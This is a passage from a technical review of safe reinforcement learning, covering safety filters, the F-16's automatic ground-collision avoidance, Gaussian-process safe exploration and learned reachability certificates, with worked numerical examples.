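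Dimitra Panagou, who co-wrote the review, also helped to develop gatekeeper, and both scenarios suit it. The proofs hold for any choice of scenario, provided the agent's actions can be predicted. On the motorway, gatekeeper simulated the agent's policy for up to 6 seconds. This is reasonable for a fixed program, but not for a human driver or an agent that explores with random actions. At the level crossing, the car moves 5 metres in half a second, and a driver who loses their nerve and brakes at that point will stop on the tracks. Model predictive shielding has to predict the agent's actions for only one interval.

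Searching over durations also takes more computation, but the filter can test them all at once. In the hallway, testing them this way cut gatekeeper's average computing time from 10.9 to 1.3 milliseconds, the same as for model predictive shielding.

All three designs assume an accurate model, and the review's equations contain no disturbance. A weak backup policy makes all three more cautious because it can rescue the system from fewer states. Hobbs and colleagues add that long simulations are more sensitive to noise, so a large terminal set that the system can reach quickly helps.

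### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing in 2014, then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS acted as the safety filter in this case, which Hobbs and colleagues use to introduce run-time assurance.

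On the F-16, Auto GCAS has a single backup manoeuvre, which is to roll until the wings are level and then pull up at 5 g. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow during this manoeuvre and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the system takes over and holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. For example, the system must stay inactive during landing and refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. This order makes sense because a filter can't protect pilots who turn it off, and one pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead them to do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Engineers used the results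 to decide that the system should step in only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to avoid a crash.

Before the system existed, the Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents and 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 and can prevent 98% of these crashes. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved in *Auto GCAS*.

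Individual rescues are convincing evidence that the system can prevent crashes, since an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up. But a count of rescues leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it can't confirm the 98% figure.

In all of these rescues, the supervised policy was a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues expect the same arrangement to work for neural networks, because the filter doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its actions. The F-16's record is only indirect evidence for this, because pilots hardly ever fly at the ground on purpose, while a learning agent may do it thousands of times if diving earns reward. A filter that prevents 98% of crashes would still allow a crash in one of every 50 of those dives.

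### Does a filter make the agent worse at its task?

Many researchers assume that a filter costs performance, because it stops the agent from trying some actions. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not. An agent that learns under a filter can end up doing as well as the best safe policy, if these conditions hold:

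- The filter changes an action if, and only if, the action could take the system out of the largest safe set.
- Every episode starts inside that set.
- The dynamics, the rewards and the filter stay the same over time.
- Rewards are bounded and the agent discounts later ones.
- The filter stays in place after training.

The proof treats the filter as part of the agent's environment. Every policy acts safely in this filtered environment, so none can earn more than the best safe policy. That policy proposes only safe actions, which the filter does not change, so it earns the same reward with or without the filter. The filter therefore does not lower the highest reward that can be earned safely. Any algorithm that reliably finds the best policy in an ordinary Markov decision process will also find it in the filtered environment, and will never leave the safe set while learning.

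The condition on the filter is the hardest to meet, because it requires exact knowledge of the largest safe set. A more cautious filter may block the best safe policy. For instance, a filter that keeps a robot at least 1 metre from every wall will never let it use a corridor 1.5 metres wide, however long it trains. The theorem also covers only the final result, not how long learning takes.

The researchers tested approximate filters on a simulated car in two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs per task. One filter simulated a learned backup policy to check that the car could still stop, and the car never violated a constraint with this filter. Another filter used only a learned estimate of V and allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two standard methods without a filter. With both filters, the agent earned at least as much reward as with the standard methods.

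In one task, which rewarded the agent for circling quickly inside a square of walls, the simulating filter also made learning faster, probably because the agent wasted less of its experience on crashes. The record of zero violations covers only the training of the task policy, which began after the researchers had trained the filter in simulation. The filter also had the advantage of looking ahead with the simulator itself, whereas a real car would have to use an imperfect model.

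### A policy that relies on its filter

The same theorem shows how a filter can hide a bad policy. In the filtered environment, the agent's reward depends on the action the machine carries out, not on the one the agent proposed. If the filter replaces acceleration with braking, an agent that proposes to accelerate towards a wall receives the same reward as one that proposes to brake. The reward therefore doesn't teach the agent to prefer braking, and a policy that is optimal with the filter may crash immediately without it.

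This matters because filters sometimes stop working. Auto GCAS must not start its manoeuvre if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it pull down into the ground. A trained pilot can keep flying without Auto GCAS, but a policy that has always had a filter may not be able to manage without one. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in a policy, not replace it. They recommend measuring how long the backup is in control and how much the filter changes the agent's actions. High values may mean that the policy depends on the filter, or that the filter is too cautious.

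### Staying safe without finishing the task

The hallway robot that kept returning to its pocket satisfied its filter's guarantee, because a safety filter ensures only that the system avoids error states, not that it reaches a goal.

Predictive safety filters can provide both. Instead of simulating a fixed backup policy, such a filter uses optimisation to find a safe plan whose first action is as close as possible to the agent's. To add a guarantee of progress, the designer chooses a cost c that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and requires every plan to end at the goal. Let J be the total cost along the plan. Once the system has taken a step with cost c, the rest of the old plan is still available and costs J − c. The filter can therefore always require the next plan to satisfy

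new J ≤ old J − ρc,

where ρ is a constant above 0 and no greater than 1. J now works like a Lyapunov function, because it falls at every step until the system reaches the goal. Adding up these steps shows that the total cost can never exceed the first plan's J divided by ρ. If the first plan costs 50 and ρ is 0.5, for example, the total is at most 100. Since this total is finite, the cost per step must shrink towards zero, which means that the system approaches the goal.

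A smaller ρ leaves the agent freer to choose its own route but lets it take longer to reach the goal. The argument assumes an exact model and a starting state from which a safe plan to the goal exists. With disturbances, the designer can usually guarantee only that the system gets close to the goal. The filter also works for only one task, whereas an ordinary filter can supervise any task with the same dynamics and error states.

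## How can an agent explore when its model of the system is uncertain?

A safety filter is only as reliable as the model that predicts what each action will do. A bound on the model's error can be too wide, which shrinks the safe set, or too narrow, which makes the guarantee false, as in the example of the car braking on a wet patch. Fisac and colleagues point out that this is a dilemma for an agent that has to learn, because a small safe set leaves it little room to explore.

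Suppose the braking car is in a closed hall, 20 metres from the nearest wall, and nobody knows how worn its brakes are. New brakes would slow it at 5 m/s². If the designer assumes that wear reduces this by at most 1 m/s², the car may approach the wall at up to 12.6 m/s. If the assumed reduction is 4 m/s², the limit is 6.3 m/s. If it is 5 m/s², no speed is safe, so the car has to stand still and can't collect the data that would show its brakes are better than assumed.

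An agent can start where even a rough model is good enough, take measurements there, and use them to narrow the bound on the model's error. It still needs a starting point, such as a policy that works in a small region.

### Predictions with an uncertainty band

To narrow the bound state by state, the agent needs a model that estimates its own error. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a prediction and a standard deviation for every input. The designer chooses a kernel, a function that specifies how closely the values at two inputs should agree. For a single variable, a common kernel is

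k(x, x′) = s² × exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)),

where s is the typical size of the unknown function and ℓ is roughly the distance over which it changes.

Suppose air currents change a drone's vertical acceleration by an unknown amount that depends on its height. Before any measurement, the model predicts zero everywhere, with a standard deviation of s. The drone then measures a value y at height x₁, with noise of standard deviation n. The model now gives, at any height x,

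prediction = k(x, x₁) × y/(s² + n²)

variance = s² − k(x, x₁)²/(s² + n²).

With more measurements, the formulas use matrices instead of these fractions. The table shows the result of a single measurement of 0.6 m/s² at 1.5 metres, with s = 1 m/s², ℓ = 0.5 metres and n = 0.1 m/s². The band extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the prediction, which covers 95% of a normal distribution.

| Height | Prediction (m/s²) | 95% band (m/s²) |
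|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.59 | 0.40 to 0.79 |
| 1.25 m | 0.52 | −0.41 to 1.46 |
| 1.0 m | 0.36 | −1.20 to 1.92 |
| 0.1 m | 0.01 | −1.95 to 1.97 |

The measurement greatly narrows the band at 1.5 metres but hardly narrows it at all near the floor. The drone has to fly lower to learn about the air there.

The formula for the variance doesn't contain y, so the width of the band depends on where the drone has measured but not on the values it measured. A surprising measurement therefore shifts the prediction without widening the band. The designer can correct this by re-estimating s and ℓ from the data, but Fisac and colleagues found that too slow to do after every measurement.

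For a safety proof, the band has to contain the truth. A model is calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|true value − prediction| ≤ β × standard deviation

in every state, for every action and after any number of measurements. The multiplier β sets the width of the band.

### Enlarging a region of attraction

Berkenkamp and colleagues use such a band to enlarge the region in which a Lyapunov function L proves that the system settles at its goal. They start with a rough model from physics, a given L, and a policy that works close to the goal. A Gaussian process learns the error of the rough model. The agent then repeats four steps:

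1. Improve the policy, using the current model.
2. Find the largest level set of L in which L is sure to fall under this policy.
3. Among the states in that set and the actions that are sure to keep the system inside it, try the pair whose effect is most uncertain.
4. Add the measurement to the model.

"Sure" here means sure under the worst case within the band. To check a level set, a computer tests a grid of states. A grid point x passes if

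L(predicted next state) + K₁ × β × standard deviation < L(x) − K₂ × τ.

K₁ is the fastest rate at which L changes with the state, so the left side is an upper bound on L after the next step. On the right, τ is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and K₂ is the most that the fall in L can differ between two states one unit apart. The margin K₂τ is therefore large enough to account for all the states between grid points.

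Suppose L is 2 at a grid point and the margin is 0.05, so the point passes only if the upper bound on L after the next step is below 1.95. The model predicts 1.7. If the uncertainty adds 0.4, the upper bound is 2.1 and the point fails. After more measurements nearby, the uncertainty might add only 0.2, which lowers the bound to 1.9, and the point passes. Every grid point in a level set has to pass, so a single failure where L is 3 limits the certified region to states where L is below 3.

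In the third step, the agent may try actions that its policy would never choose, including some that raise L, as long as the next state is sure to lie in the certified region, from which the policy can bring the system back. This gives the agent more freedom than Perkins and Barto's design, which required every action to lower L. Seeking out uncertainty within safety constraints remains a common way to explore. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) does this by planning ahead under constraints, and *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) uses a safety filter.

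Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never leaves the true region of attraction while it explores. They also prove that, after finitely many measurements, it has found at least as many safe state-action pairs as an agent that knew from the start, to within a small error ε, how every safe action changes L.

The proof needs a calibrated model and a suitable L. It also needs Lipschitz continuity, because in a system that changes abruptly, measurements on one side of the change give no information about the other. It assumes, too, that the agent can reach any safe state it chooses to test. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) object in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the method relies on someone resetting the system by hand at every time step. As with any Lyapunov function, the designer also has to check that the level set contains no error states.

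### A pendulum with the wrong mass

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum that a motor had to balance upright. Beyond a certain angle, the motor was too weak to stop the pendulum from falling. The rough model assumed too low a mass and no friction, so the policy designed for this model pushed too weakly and worked only in a small region.

Starting from that policy, the agent trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each, using the policy's total future cost as L. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown but still lay inside the true region. The researchers could calculate the true region because they had written the simulation. The new policy balanced the pendulum much better than the old one, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

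This version dropped the guarantee of thorough exploration. It also fixed β at 2, because the theoretical value is conservative and slows learning. A band of two standard deviations contains the true value about 95% of the time at any single state, but the proof requires the band to hold at all states at once. Across 1,000 grid points, the true value would lie outside the band at about 45 on average. The pendulum's safety record is encouraging, but it comes from one demonstration with two state variables and a weaker bound than the theorem requires.

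### Learning how large the disturbance is

Fisac and colleagues combine a Gaussian process model of the disturbance with reachability analysis. Their drone measures its acceleration and subtracts the model's prediction to get a sample of the disturbance in that state. The Gaussian process uses these samples to calculate a 95% band for the disturbance at every state on a grid. A solver then computes the safety value function V, using the band as the bound on the disturbance. A switching filter lets the agent fly the drone until V reaches zero.

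This computation can take seconds or minutes, while the drone keeps flying and measuring. New measurements may cast doubt on the bound in use, so the filter also tracks its confidence in that bound, which is the probability, given all the data so far, that the disturbance in the current state lies within it. If the confidence falls below a threshold, the filter takes over even if V is still positive.

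Suppose the current bound is −0.98 to 0.98 m/s², based on a prediction of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If new measurements move the prediction to 0.2, the confidence that the bound contains the true value falls only from 95% to 93%. If they move it to 0.8, the confidence falls to 64%, and a filter with a threshold of 80% takes over.

The safety guarantee can hold even if the bound is wrong in some states. A drone in a state where V is 3 can't reach an error state without passing through every value of V from 3 down to 0. If the bound is correct wherever V equals 2, the safest policy can keep V from falling below 2, however wrong the model is elsewhere. For this reason, the filter applies the action that raises V fastest instead of making the smallest correction. A higher V leaves more levels between the drone and F, and the bound has to be correct at only one of them.

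Ideally, the filter would track the probability that the bound holds throughout at least one of these levels, which would limit the risk for all future time. But this requires a joint probability over many states, and the numerical methods available to Fisac and colleagues could handle only about 25 at once. Their flights therefore used the check on the present state, which guarantees only that V is unlikely to fall at that moment.

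### Three flights

The first flight tested the filter with the original bound of 1.5 m/s² and no confidence check, while the drone alternated between hovering at mid-height and close to the floor. The drone's policy multiplied features of the state, such as the error in height, by adjustable weights, which all started at zero. The drone began in mid-air and immediately went into free fall.

When the drone reached the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust and brought it to a hover just above the floor. At first, the filter kept intervening because the learning algorithm had little success whenever it regained control. At about 40 seconds, the algorithm managed to climb towards its target. The drone never crashed, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following its reference path, with the filter intervening only during fast descents.

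Fisac and colleagues found that the filter's interventions slowed learning. Their algorithm was on-policy, meaning it learned from the results of its own actions, so it could learn little while the filter was controlling the drone.

In the second flight, the drone started with hand-tuned weights and the same bound, but it could now update the bound and check its confidence. After 10 seconds, it spent about 2 seconds calculating a new bound from its measurements. With so little data, the new bound was too narrow and the safe set too large. The drone soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the bound, its confidence fell, and the filter repeatedly kept it from descending. A third bound, based on the first 20 seconds of flight, gave a safe set between the first two in size. The drone then resumed following its path, and low confidence no longer triggered the filter.

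This worked well, judging by the final safe set that the drone computed later in the flight. The drone had left the cautious first set but had stayed inside the final one throughout. Without the confidence check, it could have flown wherever the faulty second set allowed.

The third flight used a lighter drone, which was more sensitive to wind, and a fixed bound of 2 m/s² on the model's error. This bound comfortably covered the errors in still air. About 45 seconds into the flight, the researchers switched on a fan on the ground that pointed sideways and slightly upwards, so the airflow was stronger lower down. The drone used some of its thrust to hold its position against the wind, which disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model didn't include.

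Without the confidence check, the drone hit the ground repeatedly, although its filter was working as designed. With the check, the filter detected the mismatch and kept the drone out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

The guarantee holds only while the real disturbance stays within its bound. Once the fan was on, the computed V no longer described the drone's situation, and a filter that relied on V alone could not detect this. The confidence check can, but only from measurements. The fan suited the check well because the airflow grew stronger towards the floor, so the drone could measure the change while it was still high enough to react. A sudden gust just above the floor might leave no time to react. These are also individual flights with two state variables, so they show that the check can work but do not establish how often it does.

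### How wide should the band be?

Both methods used a band of about two standard deviations. The theory supplies a larger β. One version, which Berkenkamp and colleagues use in their proof, is

β = B + 4σ × √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here σ describes the measurement noise, and γ is the most information the measurements so far could give about the unknown function. B is an upper limit on the function's norm, which grows as the function becomes larger or rougher than the kernel suggests. For example, β is about 3.5 when B = 2, σ = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 5%.

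Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, study the effect of using a smaller β in SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller on a real machine and tries only settings predicted with high confidence to perform above a minimum level. As far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the proper β with a rule of thumb, usually 2, which voids the safety guarantee. In their simulations, the true performance could fall well outside the resulting confidence band even in fairly easy problems. A more recent formula for β gave bands that were only slightly wider and kept the algorithm safe.

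However, the better formula still needs B, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive B from what engineers normally know about a machine. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer study behind their results, finds that the original dilemma remains. The algorithm tries unsafe settings if B is too small, and it can get stuck if B is far too large because it can't be confident about any new setting. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proposes estimating an upper limit on the norm from data and includes a safety proof for the resulting algorithm.

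Fiedler and colleagues instead use the Gaussian process only to choose which setting to try next. They judge safety from two limits, one on the measurement noise and one on how fast performance can change between settings. Suppose performance must stay above 3, the controller scores 5 at one setting, the noise is at most 0.5, and performance changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting. The true score is then at least 4.5, so every setting less than 0.75 units away is safe. An engineer can often work out the two limits from physics or a detailed simulation, but the guarantee fails if either is wrong.

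SafeOpt tunes settings rather than choosing an action in each state, but the criticism also applies to the methods that learn dynamics. Berkenkamp and colleagues' exploration theorem requires a known B, as do several of the newest methods.

### Plans that are safe in every plausible model

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for resets. The agent carries out a plan only if it avoids the error states and ends in a set already known to be safe under every model that fits within the band. Under at least one of these models, the plan must also pass through a state where the agent would learn something.

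The agent then learns something whether or not the real system follows the predicted path. It either reaches the informative state or finds out that the model behind the prediction was wrong. Because the agent always has a safe way back, it can make its next plan from wherever it is without returning first.

The agent decides when to stop exploring by comparing two plans. One has the highest reward any plausible model would allow, and the other has the highest reward the agent can safely count on. When these rewards are close enough, further exploration can't increase the reward much. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the system satisfies its constraints at every step, exploration ends after finitely many measurements, and the final policy is close to the best one that safe exploration can find. They also show that every method needs a lot of data in the worst case.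 With the kernel used in the drone example, the minimum number of measurements more than quadruples each time the permitted error halves.

Safe exploration can't reach some good policies. Suppose a car could jump a ditch at 20 m/s but would land in it at any lower speed. No series of small, safe changes leads from stopping in front of the ditch to jumping over it, so the guarantee doesn't cover such policies.

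There are infinitely many plausible models, so the implementation cannot check them all. It draws a finite number at random from the Gaussian process and requires the plan to be safe in every sampled model. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) shows how to use such samples to build a set that contains the real trajectory with a chosen probability.

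In simulation, the method steered a drone with six state variables and a racing car with four along a reference path. Over ten runs of each task, its accumulated error was about a tenth of that of two alternatives, one that never updated its model and one that finished exploring before it started the task. Planning for the car took 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time control. The guarantee is stronger than Berkenkamp and colleagues' because it covers error states directly and needs no resets, but these tests don't show that it holds on a real machine. It also assumes a known B and a hard limit on the noise.

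### Recovering with a backup policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) adapts model predictive shielding to a model learned with a Gaussian process. The shield simulates the agent's next action followed by a backup policy. Because the model is uncertain, each simulated state is an ellipsoid of likely states instead of a point. The shield permits the action if every ellipsoid stays clear of the error states and the last one lies entirely inside the terminal set. The designer has to supply that set and a linear backup policy in advance.

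The risks of the separate checks add up, so a permitted risk of 0.01% per step guarantees at least a 90% chance of no error over 1,000 steps. A formula gives the ellipsoids, so requiring a smaller risk makes them larger without adding computing time. Estimating such small risks by random simulation would require a huge number of samples at every step.

This method also avoids the slow learning that Fisac and colleagues saw, because the agent trains inside the learned model, where no filter interferes and a crash does no harm. The real system only supplies data for the model.

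Goodall and Belardinelli tested the filter on ten simulated tasks. By the end of training, it allowed no violations in any of them. The table compares the filter on three tasks with a form of model predictive shielding that used the exact dynamics and ran without noise, and with a standard method that adjusts a penalty during training. Each entry gives the average return over five runs, followed by the share of episodes without a violation.

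| Task | Recovery-based filter | Shielding with known dynamics | Adjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cart at a set speed while balancing a pole | 30.7 (100%) | 65.1 (100%) | 171.0 (81%) |
| Drive up a hill without hitting a wall behind | 91.3 (100%) | 81.2 (100%) | 73.2 (88%) |
| Reach a target past an awkwardly placed obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 20.2 (100%) | 34.2 (0%) |

Among the methods with no violations, the recovery-based filter had the highest return, or tied for it, in seven of the ten tasks. With the cart, however, avoiding violations still meant a much lower return.

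These figures describe the end of training. Before the model was calibrated, the filter let some violations through. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a calibrated model, but an agent in the real world most needs protection early on, when it knows the least about the system. The theorem also assumes that the likely states are nearly normally distributed, which Goodall and Belardinelli found to be broadly true in most of their tasks.

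The largest task was a one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables. At every step, the filter overrode the learned policy with the backup policy, which kept the robot upright and earned the full bonus for doing so. The backup policy could keep the robot safe only in a small set of states, and finding larger sets for complicated machines remains an open problem. Goodall and Belardinelli add that Gaussian processes require too much computation to be practical with more than about 20 state variables.

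### Limits on expected cost

Other recent methods accept the weaker guarantee of a limit on expected cost and, in exchange, work with larger systems.

Wendl and colleagues start with a cautious policy trained on old data or in a simulator. At each step, the agent adds the cost accumulated so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it takes its preferred action now and follows the cautious policy afterwards. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes its preferred action. Otherwise it follows the cautious policy. For example, with a budget of 10 and an accumulated cost of 4, the agent may take an action with an estimate of 5 but not one with an estimate of 7. The estimate includes a penalty for model uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent learns, so the agent can take its preferred action more often.

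If the model is calibrated and the cautious policy is safe, then with high probability the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. Wendl and colleagues report that their method was safer and earned more reward than earlier ones on standard simulated tasks, and they also tested it on a real robot.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* draws random models and requires the policy to stay within budget in all of them, with a small margin. The guarantee depends on at least one sampled model being close to the true system. For a system with two state variables and B = 3, the paper's formula requires more than 37,000 models for 99% confidence. In practice, far fewer were enough. On simulated pendulum and cart tasks, the agent stayed within budget in every episode, while an agent that used only the average prediction exceeded it in both tasks.

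The same paper describes tests on a remote-controlled racing car that had to drive around a pile of tyres while making 60 decisions a second. The input had 45 numbers, so the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble, a group of neural networks whose disagreement measures uncertainty, and first trained it on recorded drives. In three runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed safe, while a version that averaged the networks' cost estimates lost more energy in collisions. The safety proof covers Gaussian processes but not ensembles, so the evidence of safety for the real car comes only from these three runs.

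## Can a learned certificate be trusted in systems with many variables?

Gaussian processes become impractical above about 20 state variables, and grids above about six. For larger systems, a neural network can replace the grid. It takes the state as input and outputs an estimate of V, so the computer stores the network's weights instead of one value per grid point. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units, one of the sizes that Dallas and colleagues use for their race car, has about half a million weights, whereas a grid with 100 points for each of the car's eight variables would need 10¹⁶ values.

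Training adjusts the network's weights until the estimates roughly satisfy the equation for V at a large sample of states. The designer still supplies the constraint function l, so the network only has to learn which other states are unrecoverable. However, a good fit at the sampled states doesn't show how large the error is at other states.

### A discount that makes learning converge

Without a discount, the equation for V has false solutions that learning can settle on. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a version with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

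V(x) = (1 − γ) × l(x) + γ × min{ l(x), max over actions of V(next state) }.

One way to read this is that the episode continues after each step with probability γ, and otherwise ends with the current value of l as its score.

Repeated updates now converge because each one shrinks the gap between any two guesses at V. If two guesses differ by at most 10 in any state, their maximums over the next states also differ by at most 10. Taking the smaller of each maximum and l can't widen the gap, and multiplying by γ = 0.9 shrinks it to at most 9. Every update shrinks it again, so a gap of 100 falls below 1 after 44 updates, and all starting guesses approach the same solution. Such an update is called a contraction. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues obtain a contraction from a related discounted problem in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*.

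The discount also changes the answer, and can only raise it, because it mixes in the present value of l, which is never lower than V. On the small grid, a car 5 cells from a wall at speed 3 can't stop in time. The table shows the discounted value for this state.

| γ | Value at distance 5, speed 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | −0.05 |
| 0.99 | −0.90 |
| No discount | −1 |

With γ = 0.8, this lost state appears safe. A γ close to 1 avoids the mistake but slows convergence. Shrinking a gap of 100 to below 1 takes 459 updates with γ = 0.99, compared with 44 with γ = 0.9.

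False solutions of the undiscounted equation err in the other direction, towards caution. In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove that in a deterministic system, any solution that certifies at least one state is a valid certificate, and that the true solution is the highest of these. They add a training term that favours higher solutions, but note that learning without a discount generally has no guarantee of converging when a network stores the values.

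*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sums a running cost along the trajectory, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, instead of taking the minimum. It proves that the total is negative exactly in the states from which the system can reach the target set.

### Learning from single transitions

Q-learning needs a value for each action as well as each state:

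Q(x, u) = (1 − γ) × l(x) + γ × min{ l(x), max over u′ of Q(next state, u′) }.

The agent takes action u in state x, observes the next state and calculates the right-hand side, called the target. If l is 3, the best Q in the next state is 1, and γ is 0.98, the target is 0.06 + 0.98 = 1.04. If the network's current estimate is 2, training lowers it towards 1.04. The best Q in a state gives V, and the action that achieves it is the safest one. If there are too many actions to compare, a second network learns to pick the best.

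Q-learning requires only observed transitions, not equations of motion. But the agent needs transitions from near error states, so it usually trains in a simulator. If Q is stored in a table and the agent keeps trying every action in every state, Q-learning converges under standard conditions because the update is a contraction. With a neural network, correcting the value of one state also changes the values of others, so the convergence proof no longer applies.

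### Combining safety with a task

Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, a method from 2022, uses a learned safety value to decide what the agent should optimise. The agent maximises its reward among the policies that stay safe when it is inside the safe set, and minimises the worst future violation when it is outside.

Ganai and colleagues point out that this method assumes a deterministic system and policy. Its training signal is also weak. If the worst violation ahead has size 3, the agent gains nothing by avoiding ten others of size 2. An agent outside the safe set may also never return to it, even from states where returning is possible.

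Ganai and colleagues' own method from 2023, iterative reachability estimation, uses the probability φ that the agent will ever enter an error state. This probability is 1 in an error state and otherwise equals the average φ of the possible next states. The agent weights its reward by 1 − φ and its total cost by φ, where φ is calculated for the safest policy. For deterministic systems, they prove that the best policy returns to the safe set whenever it can, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1.

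The unified operator that Rao and colleagues published in October 2026 combines reward and safety into one value. Roughly, an action is worth either the total reward it leads to or K times the safety value of the agent's policy, whichever is smaller, where K is a constant. A risky action with a reward of 80 and a scaled safety value of −5 is worth −5. A safe action with a reward of 60 and a scaled safety value of 100 is worth 60, so the agent prefers it.

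K has to be large enough that safety never limits the value of a safe action. The convergence theorem requires it to be at least

(2 − γ) × R / ((1 − γ) × δ),

where R is the highest reward per step and δ is the smallest safety value, before scaling, that any safe policy has inside the safe set. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.1, K must be at least 1,010. Such large values can make training numerically unstable, so Rao and colleagues tune K by hand and set it as high as they can.

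The neural version of the unified method, which the theorem doesn't cover, earned more reward than a policy with a last-moment safety filter in ten of the eleven simulated tasks. On a two-legged walker with a speed limit, for example, it earned 2,057 and the filtered policy earned 576. The filtered policy's highest average cost per episode was 0.35, compared with 0.03 for the unified method. This is good evidence that learning the task and safety together can beat adding a filter.

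### Training against an opponent

A controller can learn to handle disturbances by training against another network that learns to cause failures. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller to raise Q and an opponent to lower it. The opponent receives the controller's action before choosing a disturbance, and it learns faster so that it can keep up with the controller's changes.

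The result is a safety filter that works like the one for racing drivers but includes the disturbance. It picks the action closest to the agent's that satisfies

min over disturbances of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x)),

where β(V) is no greater than V. With the exact Q, the filter keeps the system in the largest safe set, even under the worst disturbance, without using its equations of motion.

In practice, the filter uses the opponent network to predict the worst disturbance instead of searching for it. An opponent trained against only one controller may not produce the worst response to other actions, so the researchers train it further against controllers saved from many training runs. They prove that if the opponent's response is the worst among similar ones, an action that passes the test also withstands those similar responses, though a very different disturbance may still be worse.

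On a pendulum with two state variables, the learned set nearly matched the grid solution and was much larger than the sets from two hand-designed functions. The harder test used a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. The opponent could push anywhere on the robot's body with up to 50 newtons, and the robot failed if a corner of its torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. The new filter kept the robot safe in all 50 trials. A last-moment filter kept it safe in 38% of trials, and without a filter it stayed safe in 16%.

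Part of this advantage may come from the test design, because the disturbances came from the same opponent network that the new filter uses to make its predictions. Also, with no failures in fifty trials, the true failure rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence.

### Fitting the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

When the equations of motion are known, a network can learn the Hamilton-Jacobi equation directly, without any trial runs. DeepReach, the method that Dallas and colleagues build on, writes the value at time t as

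V(x, t) = l(x) + (T − t) × N(x, t),

where N is the network and T is the final time. At T the second term vanishes, so V equals l there, as the equation requires. At earlier times, the computer calculates the slopes of V, puts them into the equation and adjusts N to reduce the remaining error. Training begins near the final time and gradually works backwards.

DeepReach normally samples states uniformly, so few samples lie near the boundary of the safe set. Dallas and colleagues add states from barely safe paths, which they trace backwards. On such a path, the car is moving parallel to the track's edge when it touches it, because a car that reached the edge at an angle would normally cross it. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a classical result about optimal paths, uses this condition to give equations for the rest of the path.

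Most of the gain came when training was short or the time horizon was long. All the failure rates below are for a simulated race car.

| Training | Boundary paths | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, 30,000 training rounds | 30% | 66% |
| Three hidden layers, 30,000 training rounds | 45% | 50% |
| Three hidden layers, 70,000 rounds, 4.5 seconds ahead | 16% | 35% |
| Three hidden layers, 70,000 rounds, 6 seconds ahead | 36% | 47% |

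With longer training the gap narrowed, and the failure rate fell to 8%. Dallas and colleagues also compared the learned safe sets with one from a larger network trained for longer, because computing the exact set was intractable for this car. The average overlap, measured as the shared part divided by everything in either set, never exceeded 0.75. The overlap shows how closely the networks agree, not how accurate the learned sets are.

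The researchers also tested a filter on a real car, with a human driver on an oval track. It slowed the car from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s at the turns and kept it on the track. In one turn the driver steered too little, and in a simulation the driver's own commands took the car off the track. The filter took about 3 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for racing. The test shows only that the filter worked on that track with that driver.

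### Learned Lyapunov and barrier functions

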